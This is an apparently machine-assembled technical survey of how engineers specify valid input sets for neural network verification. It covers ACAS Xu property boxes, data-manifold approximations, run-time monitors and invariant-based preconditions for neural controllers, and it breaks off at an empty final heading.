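# Specifying the valid input domain for neural network correctness properties

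## What a verifier proves and how the input set enters

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing checks only the individual inputs that are run, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many at once. The proof applies only to inputs that satisfy its precondition, the condition on inputs under which an engineer claims the property. For a network that reads camera images or medical records, nobody can write down exactly which inputs will occur in use, so every proof needs a stand-in for that set. If the stand-in is poor, even a correct proof can give the engineer little information about how the system will behave in use.

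### The verification query

A network with n inputs and m outputs computes a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through a series of layers without looping back. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. A popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z.

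Full correctness is out of reach for most such networks. As Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, people use deep learning for jobs like image recognition because nobody can define those jobs mathematically. Engineers can still state narrower properties, each with a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the output must then meet. Write X for the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition and Y for the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition. The verification query is then:

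*for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.*

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) formulates as an x in X whose output falls outside Y. If one exists, the verifier returns it. Otherwise, the property is proved and X becomes the verified set.

Often the tool neither proves the property nor finds a counterexample before its time runs out. Under the scoring rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool gets ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for a timeout, an error or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

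Tools that approximate can return "unknown" because they overestimate the set of possible outputs. As Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) explain in *VeriFlow*, such a tool encloses X in a simple shape and propagates that shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it where necessary so that it contains every possible output. If the final shape lies inside Y, the property holds. If it lies only partly inside Y, the result is "unknown", since the part outside may be only an effect of the enlargement.

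### Why most tools want linear constraints

Most tools take X as a list of linear constraints, which are inequalities that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a constant. The simplest case is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input.

Linear constraints make a ReLU network easier to verify. Once we fix whether each neuron's sum is positive or negative, each ReLU either copies its sum or outputs zero, so the whole network computes a single linear function. If linear inequalities also define X and the violation of the postcondition, finding a counterexample for a given combination of signs means solving a system of linear inequalities, which standard algorithms do quickly. A network with k neurons has up to 2ᵏ such combinations, so a good verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one. Abu Zaid and colleagues note that curved constraints require more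 general but slower solvers.

The limits on which constraints a verifier supports can distort the input set. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues wanted to verify a network over a Euclidean ball. Verifiers at the time did not support the non-linear constraint that defines a ball, so they used the smallest cube containing it instead. In two dimensions this adds little area, since a disc fills 79% of its square. In ten dimensions the ball fills only about 0.25% of its cube, so nearly all of the region the verifier has to check lies outside the ball.

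The limit comes more from the tools than from the query language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the new version of the field's standard query format, lets users multiply variables together, so they can at least express a curved X. The format also has an "or", and Kaulen and colleagues confirm that competition queries can use one in the precondition. X can therefore be a union of boxes, which approximates an irregular shape better than one box does.

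### Valid inputs and the data manifold

The set of valid inputs, V, contains those that can occur in the intended use. Each input arises from some state of the world, and *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) defines a "feasible input space" in much this sense, adding that in general nobody can compute or represent it directly. Sometimes the inputs are physical quantities with known limits, such as the distances and speeds in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. More often, an engineer has training data sampled from V and some informal knowledge of the rest.

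The difficulty is extreme for images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and most points in that space are, in Albarghouthi's words, "meaningless noise". According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a thin, curved region of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes a manifold as a smooth object of some dimension d inside a space of higher dimension p, generalising curves and surfaces. For example, the skin of a cylinder sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it.

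A surface has no volume in the space around it, so almost every point in any box that encloses a curved surface lies off the surface, however tight the box is.

Authors do not always separate V from the manifold. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will encounter in operation. They argue that a specification should range over only those inputs, but concede that in most cases these inputs have no precise mathematical definition. Keeping the two ideas separate helps because the intended use determines V, and the manifold is a hypothesis about V's shape.

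### X too large, X too small

If X contains points outside V, the property may fail at one of them. The verifier then returns an off-domain counterexample, an input in X that violates the property but could not occur in use. The proof fails even though the network may satisfy the property everywhere on V.

If X leaves out part of V, the proof may succeed, but the network will still receive inputs in service that the proof does not cover. A single set can have both faults, including some inputs outside V and omitting some inside it.

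An input set X that is too large is easier to notice than one that is too small, because the verifier returns an absurd input as a counterexample. When X is too small, the verifier gives no warning. It correctly reports that the property holds on X, but it hasn't checked the valid inputs outside X.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), f = h₁ + h₂.

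At most one of the two differences is positive, so f = |x₁ − x₂|. The inputs x₁ and x₂ could be readings from two sensors that measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, with f as their disagreement. The required property is f ≤ 0.2. If the sensors never differ by more than 0.1 in practice, V is the part of the unit square where |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1, a strip along the diagonal.

An engineer who knows only the range of each sensor will set X to the whole square. At the point (1, 0), the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so f = 1 and the property fails. The verifier correctly reports a violation, but no pair of working sensors will produce that reading.

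Now add the strip to the precondition. In the notation of VNN-LIB 2.0, which counts from zero, and leaving out the lines that declare the network, the query reads:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[1] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.2))
```

The last line is the negation of the property because the file describes the counterexample the solver should look for. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and f = x₁ − x₂. A counterexample would need this difference to be above 0.2 and at most 0.1, which is impossible. The case x₁ < x₂ is symmetric. No counterexample exists, which proves the property for the strip.

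An approximating tool can reach the same result. It bounds each neuron separately by 0.1 and adds the bounds to get f ≤ 0.2, which is just enough. If the property were f ≤ 0.15, the tool would return "unknown", although the true maximum on the strip is 0.1. Adding the bounds doesn't account for the two neurons never being active together.

Two right-angled triangles with legs of 0.9 lie outside the strip. Their combined area is 0.81, so the strip covers 19% of the square. With the network unchanged, the verdict depended entirely on whether X included the other 81%.

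X did not have to match V exactly. The network satisfies the property wherever |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.2, a wider band that covers 36% of the square. Any X that contains the strip and stays inside the band gives a proof for every valid input. This matters if the tool accepts only boxes. Nine overlapping squares of side 0.2, starting with [0, 0.2]² and moving up the diagonal in steps of 0.1, contain the whole strip. Their union covers 28% of the unit square and includes many impossible readings, but the property holds there too because the two coordinates differ by at most 0.2 within each square. X can be larger than V because valid readings differ by at most 0.1, while the property holds for differences up to 0.2. A network with less margin would need a more accurate X.

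For the undersized set, suppose the engineer has three training points, (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9), and draws a box around each one, extending 0.05 in every direction. All three proofs succeed. The boxes together cover 3% of the square, or about 16% of the strip. The reading (0.3, 0.3) is valid, and f is zero there, but no proof applies to it.

### Small balls around the training data

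The input set is usually a union of small regions around the training inputs, such as three boxes around three data points. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the most common way to approximate the manifold. The property is generally local robustness, which requires the network to assign the same class to every input within a distance ε of a given input of known class. Engineers like this specification because it needs only data and a value for ε, not a model of V.

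In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) measured how many test images fall inside balls around training images. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. One test image of the digit 1 was 0.5294 from its closest training image, but they found an image 0.2 from that training image that the network misclassified as an 8. No provable ball around the training image can include the misclassified image, so none can reach the test image. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and in every class even the two most similar images were further apart than that. The balls around training images covered 0% of the test images.

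The choice of distance partly explains this. Shifting a pen stroke sideways by its own width turns some pixels from black to white, the largest possible change in L∞ distance, while the digit stays the same. But Geng and colleagues found that verifiable radii under Euclidean distance were also much smaller than the distances between real images. Enlarging the balls does not help when the space between them contains inputs on which the network actually fails.

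The opposite policy is to verify over every possible pixel value. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) worked with a network from Audi that computes a car's next waypoint from a camera image. Verifying over the full range of every pixel always produced a counterexample. Experts rejected these images, some of which had no texture, because they were so far from anything a driver would meet. Abu Zaid and colleagues had a similar result when they checked whether a digit classifier was always confident when it labelled an image 0 or 9. A conventional verifier returned patches of noise as counterexamples.

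Toledo and colleagues call such results "false property violations". They regard the function that a network approximates as partial, so they treat the network's behaviour away from the data as undefined and time spent repairing it as wasted. This is persuasive for noise that no camera could produce, but less so for inputs that a faulty camera could. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, degrading sensor mounts and unexpectedly heavy fog among the causes of unfamiliar data in service. An image without texture is impossible on a clear motorway, but a covered lens might produce one. Before discarding a counterexample, engineers have to decide whether V includes the failures of their own equipment.

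### Checks while the system runs

An engineer who cannot describe V in advance can also use a run-time monitor, which checks each input, or the network's response to it, while the system is in use. The inputs that the monitor accepts form the set A. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether they check for breaches of the operating conditions, departures from the training data, or inputs that the particular network handles badly.

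An operational design domain (ODD) specifies the operating conditions a system is designed for, such as weather, location and time of day. Hodge and colleagues warn against assuming that safety guarantees still hold once the system leaves its ODD.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those produced by the process that generated the training data. It can still lie inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images.

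With a monitor, the proof has to cover only the inputs the monitor accepts, A. If A lies inside X, the proof covers every accepted input, even if nobody has described V. Cheng and colleagues used this idea in their assume-guarantee method, which makes the proof conditional on an assumption and checks the assumption during operation. In the two-sensor example, a monitor could reject any reading with |x₁ − x₂| > 0.1, and A would then equal the verified strip. A monitor that accepted only the three small boxes around the training points would give an equally sound guarantee, but it would reject about 84% of valid readings if those were spread evenly over the strip.

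## Physical input ranges and the ACAS Xu boxes

A box is easiest to justify as an input set when each input is a physical quantity with a unit. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) whether to turn away from another aircraft (the intruder). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated ten properties of a neural-network version of the system, and researchers still use them to compare verifiers.

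### The system and its inputs

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" (COC) means that the ownship can stay on course. The other four are weak turns left or right at 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns left or right at 3 degrees per second. In the original design, the system looks up its advice in precomputed tables. For each encounter state, a table holds the expected cost of every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports one table for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million encounter states in each.

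The full lookup table takes over 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It outputs a score for each advisory, the lowest being the best, and takes five inputs:

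| Input | Meaning | Unit | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

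Angles run counterclockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left.

### Four of the ten properties

Each property applies to particular networks. Where the table below gives no bound for an input, the full range applies.

| Property | Networks | Box | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 45 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC scores at most 1,500 |
| 3 | 42 (all except previous COC with τ = 60, 80 or 100) | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC does not have the lowest score |
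| 7 | previous COC, τ = 100 | full range of all five inputs | neither strong turn has the lowest score |
| 8 | previous weak left, τ = 100 | −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | weak left or COC has the lowest score |

An engineer can translate these numbers into an encounter and judge it. In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways. Property 3 therefore tests whether the network detects an emergency, and has little bearing on whether its advice would prevent a collision. The calculation needs only school physics, and a pilot who knows nothing about neural networks could dispute any of the bounds, whereas an expert has no comparable way to check a box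 over 784 pixel values.

### What verifiers found

Katz and colleagues checked the properties with Reluplex, a verifier that extends the simplex method for solving linear inequalities. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. Reluplex proved property 1 on 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, the one that covers the full input range.

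Property 2 has the same box as property 1 and requires only that COC is never the worst-scoring advisory. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and so can score COC badly after a turn even when the intruder is far away. That may be sound engineering, but it means the system did not need to satisfy the original property, so the postcondition was wrong even if the box was well chosen.

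The violation of property 8 was a real fault. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Boniol and colleagues later checked the tables and found that the relevant one satisfies property 8 at every grid point.

Boniol and colleagues also report that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail on some of the tables, and conclude that what is proved about the networks can be false of the system they approximate. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues left out, and both hold on the table for a previous COC. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but Boniol and colleagues used a compressed form of the tables that keeps only the winning advisory, so they must have checked reworded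 versions of those two properties.

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex, which needed nearly eight hours for property 3 alone. ACAS Xu was still a regular benchmark in the 2025 verification competition, whose rules limit the combined timeouts for a benchmark to six hours. Kaulen and colleagues report that all seven tools took part in the ACAS Xu benchmark and that many queries were solved within seconds. These networks are now small test cases, with about 13,000 parameters compared with 138 million in the competition's largest network.

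Some tools also return more than a single counterexample. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, divide the input set into pieces on which the network is linear and record which outputs each piece produces, so they can trace every violating output back to its inputs. An engineer can then check whether any part of the violating region could occur in flight, which a single counterexample cannot show.

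### Who chose the bounds

In slides on certification, Pagetti (2023) describes the operating domain of ACAS Xu as "pre-defined ranges of inputs", taken initially from the lookup tables.

The bounds of the individual properties appear to be fractions of these ranges. Property 1 covers exactly the fastest 5% of the ownship's speed range and the slowest 5% of the intruder's, while property 3 covers the fastest 20% of both. The distance of 55,947.691 feet in property 1 was probably converted from a round number in the network's rescaled input units, since a safety distance is unlikely to be chosen to a thousandth of a foot.

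Because the inputs have units, we can compare the bounds with aviation standards. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the ACAS Xu standards limit ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Property 1 starts at 1,145 feet per second, or 678 knots. If the standards define the valid inputs V, the box for property 1 contains none of them, and the 110 hours of proof concern encounters that cannot occur. At least one aircraft exceeds the limit in about 97% of the volume of the box for property 3. Katz and colleagues could not have consulted the standards in 2017 because they date from 2020, but anyone who cites the proofs today can check the properties against them.

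The full range's upper limit on distance is also too low. It is 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), but Christensen and colleagues cite a requirement to track head-on intruders from 14 nautical miles. The system may not need to advise a turn at 12 nautical miles, but the software will still receive that reading, and no proof over these boxes covers the network's output for it.

### How much of the range property 3 covers

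To find the share of the full range inside the box for property 3, divide the width of each side by the full width for that input and multiply the results:

(300 / 60,760) × (0.12 / 2π) × (0.0416 / 2π) × (220 / 1,100) × (240 / 1,200) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

The input box for property 3 fills about one part in 40 million of the full ACAS Xu input domain by volume. Property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 and property 8 about one in 900. Property 4 fixes ψ at zero, so its input set has no volume.

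The calculation shows how much of the input space a proof of property 3 does not cover. It doesn't measure how often aircraft enter the box, which depends on traffic. The box's share of the input space also changes with the choice of coordinates. If we measure the intruder's position by area on a map instead of by distance and angle, the share falls to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, although the box contains the same encounters.

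At these closing speeds, an intruder crosses the 300-foot depth of the box in about 0.15 seconds. Christensen and colleagues give the update rate as roughly once per second, so most such head-on encounters would never produce a reading inside the box.

A small or rarely visited region can still be important, because collisions are rare too. In most of the input range, the ownship doesn't need to turn, and the networks are most accurate there. Boniol and colleagues compared five networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables. The networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of states where it gives COC, but on only 57% to 70% of states where it advises a turn. An average over the whole input range would largely hide this weakness.

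### Corners and edges

Like the square in the two-sensor example, the box for property 7 contains impossible inputs. At ρ = 0, both aircraft are at the same point, so the direction to the intruder is undefined. The box also includes an intruder speed of zero, which is possible for a hovering drone but not for an aeroplane in level flight.

A less obvious problem is that a box over the five current inputs can't express whether the system would ever have given the previous advisory. Property 2 fails in situations where the system has already told the ownship to turn, although the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away. The distance can change by at most about 1,260 feet in one second, so the system must have ordered or repeated that turn when the intruder was at least about 54,700 feet away. Whether it ever does so depends on its earlier advice and on how both aircraft moved.

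A single box can leave out relevant angles where the scale jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. Property 3 requires ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, which includes intruders whose heading is up to 2.4 degrees to one side of exactly head-on. An intruder just as far to the other side has a ψ between −3.14 and −3.10 and falls outside the box. A union of two boxes would cover both sides, and Katz and colleagues used one for θ in property 6. The missing side matters because networks may have particular difficulty at this jump, as Christensen and colleagues suspect. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly there.

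### Between the values of τ, and sensor error

Networks exist for only nine values of τ, including 5 and 10 seconds, but in flight τ can also fall between them, at 7 seconds for example. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), each network is used for an interval of τ values. Since τ is not an input to the network, a proof about the network holds throughout its interval. The proof does not show that advice learned for one value suits the rest of the interval. A property may also hold for one network and fail for the next, in which case the guarantee ends when the software switches from the first to the second.

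The five inputs are estimates from sensors, so a proof over a box covers sensor readings rather than actual encounters. If the heading estimate can be wrong by 3 degrees, an exactly head-on intruder may produce a reading outside the box for property 3, which is only 2.4 degrees wide in ψ. To cover every real encounter in a box, an engineer has to widen it on each side by the largest possible sensor error and verify the wider box, which requires the error to have a known maximum.

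Katz and colleagues tested sensitivity to small input changes at five arbitrary points. At two of them, the advisory stayed the same for all changes up to 0.025, but a change of at most 0.05 could alter it. At the other three, it stayed the same for all changes up to 0.1. If these figures are fractions of each input's range, 0.025 corresponds to about 1,500 feet of distance and 9 degrees of angle, which would leave a fair margin for sensor error at those points. Five points are too few to conclude anything about the rest of the range.

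### Dividing the range between networks and table

Ten boxes leave most of the input range unverified. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed addressing this with a hybrid system that keeps part of the lookup table on board. They treat the table as the specification and divide the input space along its grid lines, so that every small box has table entries at its corners. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that any advisory the network can issue there matches the table's advisory at one of the corners. If the proof fails, the aircraft stores that box with its table entries.

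In flight, a run-time monitor checks whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, the table supplies the advisory; otherwise, the network does. The monitor's accepted set A consists only of boxes with a proof, so A lies inside X by construction. Inputs that the monitor rejects still get an answer.

Damour and colleagues made verification feasible by setting τ to zero and fixing the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder. They divided the remaining inputs, distance and two angles, into 304,000 boxes. They first ran a fast approximate verifier, which took about 15 minutes per network design, then ran slower exact tools on the undecided boxes for another 48 to 63 hours. They justify the fixed speeds by noting that slower aircraft mostly receive similar advice, but this doesn't extend the guarantee to any other pair of speeds.

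Christensen and colleagues released an open version in 2026 for a simplified horizontal system with 40 networks. They compared each network with the table at all 53,792 of its grid points and stored every point where the two disagreed. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of points on average, and the whole system fits in 4.76 MiB. In flight, the software rounds each reading to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs from a finite list already checked by the team. This design removes the need to describe a continuous set of valid inputs, but it introduces a rounding error that affects the advice in the same way as sensor error. The simplified system fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, or 118 knots, whereas the standards cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network.

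ACAS Xu may not need the networks. Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables exactly, using decision diagrams that share repeated parts of the decision logic. The diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB for each previous advisory, small enough for aircraft hardware. Because they omit the scores, they can't yet handle several intruders at once, when ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each intruder.

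All three designs aim to reproduce the table's advice. Showing that aircraft stay apart when they follow this advice requires a closed-loop proof, which models the controller together with the motion of both aircraft.

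## Input sets derived from the dynamics of a controlled system

A controller partly determines its own inputs. Each command to an aircraft or a car changes its position and speed, and the controller's next input is a measurement of the result. Physics limits how far the system can move between two readings. An input set defined only by a range for each sensor does not account for this history, which is why property 2 of ACAS Xu could fail in encounters that may never arise. With a model of the motion, an engineer can work out which inputs can follow a given input.

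### Reachable sets and invariants

Let I be a set of initial states. The reachable set contains every state the system can arrive at from a state in I while the controller is running. If the model of the system's motion is accurate and I includes every real starting state, the reachable set contains every valid input.

The reachable set is hard to use directly as a precondition. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* points out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system with non-linear motion reaches an unsafe state. The set also depends on the network, whose commands steer the system, so retraining the network changes the inputs it receives.

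An inductive invariant avoids both problems. It is a set of states that contains I and excludes every unsafe state, and from any state in the set, every permitted command leads to a state in the set. It therefore contains every state the system can reach, however long it runs. The continuous-time counterpart is a positively invariant set, which *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) defines as a set that no trajectory leaves once it has started inside. An invariant may also include states that the system never visits. If the engineer defines the permitted commands without reference to a particular network, the same invariant applies to every network that outputs only those commands.

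### An invariant as the precondition

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a method called VerSAILLE. Its main example is adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another along a single lane. The gap between the cars is p, the speed at which it closes is c (negative if the gap is growing), and the braking that the network commands is b (negative for acceleration). The network reads p and c and chooses b at least once every T seconds.

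The engineer first writes a control envelope, a rule that says which commands are allowed in each state without choosing between them. Braking at the maximum rate B is always allowed. Any other command is allowed only if an emergency stop would still work T seconds later. The engineer then proves, with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, that no controller obeying the envelope ever crashes. The proof uses this invariant, named accInv:

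*p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ c²*

Braking at rate B from a closing speed of c uses up c²/(2B) of the gap before the approach stops, so accInv contains the states from which an emergency stop succeeds.

Next, a tool called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula about the network's input and output together, named accCtrlFml. Its central condition applies the same inequality to the state T seconds later:

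*2B(p − cT + ½bT²) > (c − bT)²*

A further condition rules out a crash between two decisions. The last step is to verify the network against the specification

*accInv → accCtrlFml*

by searching for a state in accInv where the network's command breaks accCtrlFml. If there is none, the network inherits the envelope's guarantee for trips of any length. In the notation of the verification query, X is accInv, and the set Y of acceptable outputs varies with the input.

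Teuber and colleagues set T to 0.1 and B to 100. In metres and seconds, that is about ten times the braking of a road car, so the example is a benchmark rather than a vehicle design. With a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, an emergency stop takes a distance of 25²/200 = 3.125, so the state is in accInv. If the car doesn't brake for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and the car can no longer stop in time. Solving the inequality for b shows that the network must command braking of about 22 or more.

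One network, with four layers of 64 neurons, gave the wrong command near this state, and the simulated car crashed. Its commands were unsafe on about 3% of inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained it with extra runs that started in the failing regions. They then proved it safe throughout accInv, except in a small region with gaps of at most 0.08, where they suggest using a backup controller that brakes.

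The check covered gaps from 0 to 100 and speeds up to 200 in either direction, and accInv fills about 47% of that rectangle. Some of the excluded inputs can occur in traffic. If a slow car cuts in too close, the state falls outside accInv because no command can prevent a collision. If a fast car merges just ahead and pulls away, with a gap of 1 growing at a speed of 20, the state also falls outside, because the squared speed (400) exceeds 200 times the gap (200). The proof doesn't cover a trip that starts this way, even though the encounter is harmless.

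### Curved sets and linear verifiers

The term c² makes the boundary of accInv a parabola, but most verifiers accept only linear constraints. Approximating the parabola with straight lines outside it lets in states where a crash is unavoidable, so the proof must fail, while lines inside it exclude the states closest to the edge, where a wrong command is most dangerous. Teuber and colleagues tried the inner lines with NNV, a tool that analyses a network together with its surroundings. For gaps between 2 and 3, they could verify the retrained network on this smaller set, but also the original network, which they had already seen crash.

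Their own algorithm, Mosaic, keeps the exact curve. It works in four steps:

1. It encloses each curved constraint between linear pieces above and below, and keeps the original constraint for later.
2. It divides the input space along these linear pieces into regions that do not overlap, and writes one linear query per region, joining the unsafe outputs with "or".
3. It passes each query to an existing linear verifier.
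4. It tests every reported counterexample against the exact curve. A ReLU network is linear on the region around a counterexample, so a solver can replace the network with that linear function and has only the inputs left as unknowns.

The second step keeps the number of queries manageable. For one collision-avoidance network, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while expanding the formula directly could have produced 39 trillion cases. The last step removes false counterexamples without losing real ones.

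In a comparison on cruise control, four closed-loop tools started from 0.009% of the states that Mosaic covered. Of the four, only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds. Mosaic took 124 seconds to guarantee safety for unlimited time, not counting the work of devising and proving the envelope.

Some invariants are simple enough not to need these methods. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The precondition is that the concentration in the patient's blood is at or below a safe limit. The postcondition is that this concentration plus the peak from the new dose is also at or below the limit. In the paper's model of the body, the peak is proportional to the dose, so both conditions are linear. A proof in the Rocq proof assistant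 extends the result to any number of doses. The definition of a treatable patient still contains ordinary ranges, including a weight of 50 to 100 kg, which leaves out many real patients.

### Vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues also applied VerSAILLE to networks that output climb or descend instructions for pilots. The unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They took the invariant from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues on the same family of systems. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, height differences up to 8,000 feet, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the conflict.

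Each previous advisory has its own network, and the team checked eight of these networks. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in under half an hour. The other six failed, and Mosaic listed every failing region, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb and the network then advises a strong descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

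Engineers can retrain a network on its failing regions or hand those regions to a fallback controller. The proofs for the two networks that passed are limited because they leave out "clear of conflict" advice and because one of the six failing networks may take over once the advisory changes. Both passing networks also produced counterexamples when the intruder was allowed to climb or descend.

### Following the aircraft forward in time

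An engineer without a proved envelope can compute an approximate reachable set instead. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for a vertical system of their own design. They divided the input space into 653,600 small boxes and used a verifier to find every advisory that each network could give in each box, which took 52.5 million queries but only 5.5 hours of processor time. They marked all boxes 40 seconds before the conflict as reachable. For each reachable box and possible advisory, they computed the region where the aircraft could be one second later and marked every box it touched. They repeated this step until the marked set stopped changing, and the final set contained no near collisions.

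The result depends on how precisely the pilot flies. In the strictest model, the pilot answers an ordinary climb or descend advisory with an acceleration of exactly 12.2 ft/s². Julian and Kochenderfer then widened the permitted range in both directions:

| Permitted deviation (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
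| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

At 5 ft/s², the range includes every acceleration that the system's design assumed after a climb or descend advisory. It doesn't include the full range assumed under "clear of conflict", which was 10.7 ft/s² in either direction. The failure at 6 ft/s² doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, because the marked set includes states that the aircraft can't reach.

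The proof also failed when the pilot could react up to three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advice, which made near collisions reachable. Blocking a second reversal restored the proof. A similar system for turns could be verified only when the intruder flew straight and slightly slower than the ownship, and a position error of 5% was enough to make verification fail.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* objects that Julian and Kochenderfer check the aircraft only at one-second intervals. This makes little difference for the turning system. The proved separation was 1,046 feet, and the aircraft can close by at most 193 feet in half a second, so they stay more than 850 feet apart between checks. For the vertical system at 5 ft/s², the margin is only one foot, which the aircraft could lose between checks.

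*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* bounds the system's motion at every instant and follows only states that can arise from a specified set of initial states. The paper applies this method to the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude. In every initial state, the intruder has just come within 8,000 feet and is heading inwards. After 12 days of computing, the method had proved 90.3% of these initial states safe. Intruders approaching from the front left or front right were the hardest, with about 75% proved. The starting distance is short, since head-on aircraft would cover 8,000 feet in about six seconds at the assumed speeds, and the networks accept distances more than seven times as long.

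All these methods reject a system if it can reach an unsafe state, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) replaces the hard limits on motion with a probability for each possible outcome. The method assigns each box of inputs an upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state, assuming the worst advisory and the worst next box every time. The bound can be wrong if the supplied probabilities are wrong.

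### Assumptions about the world

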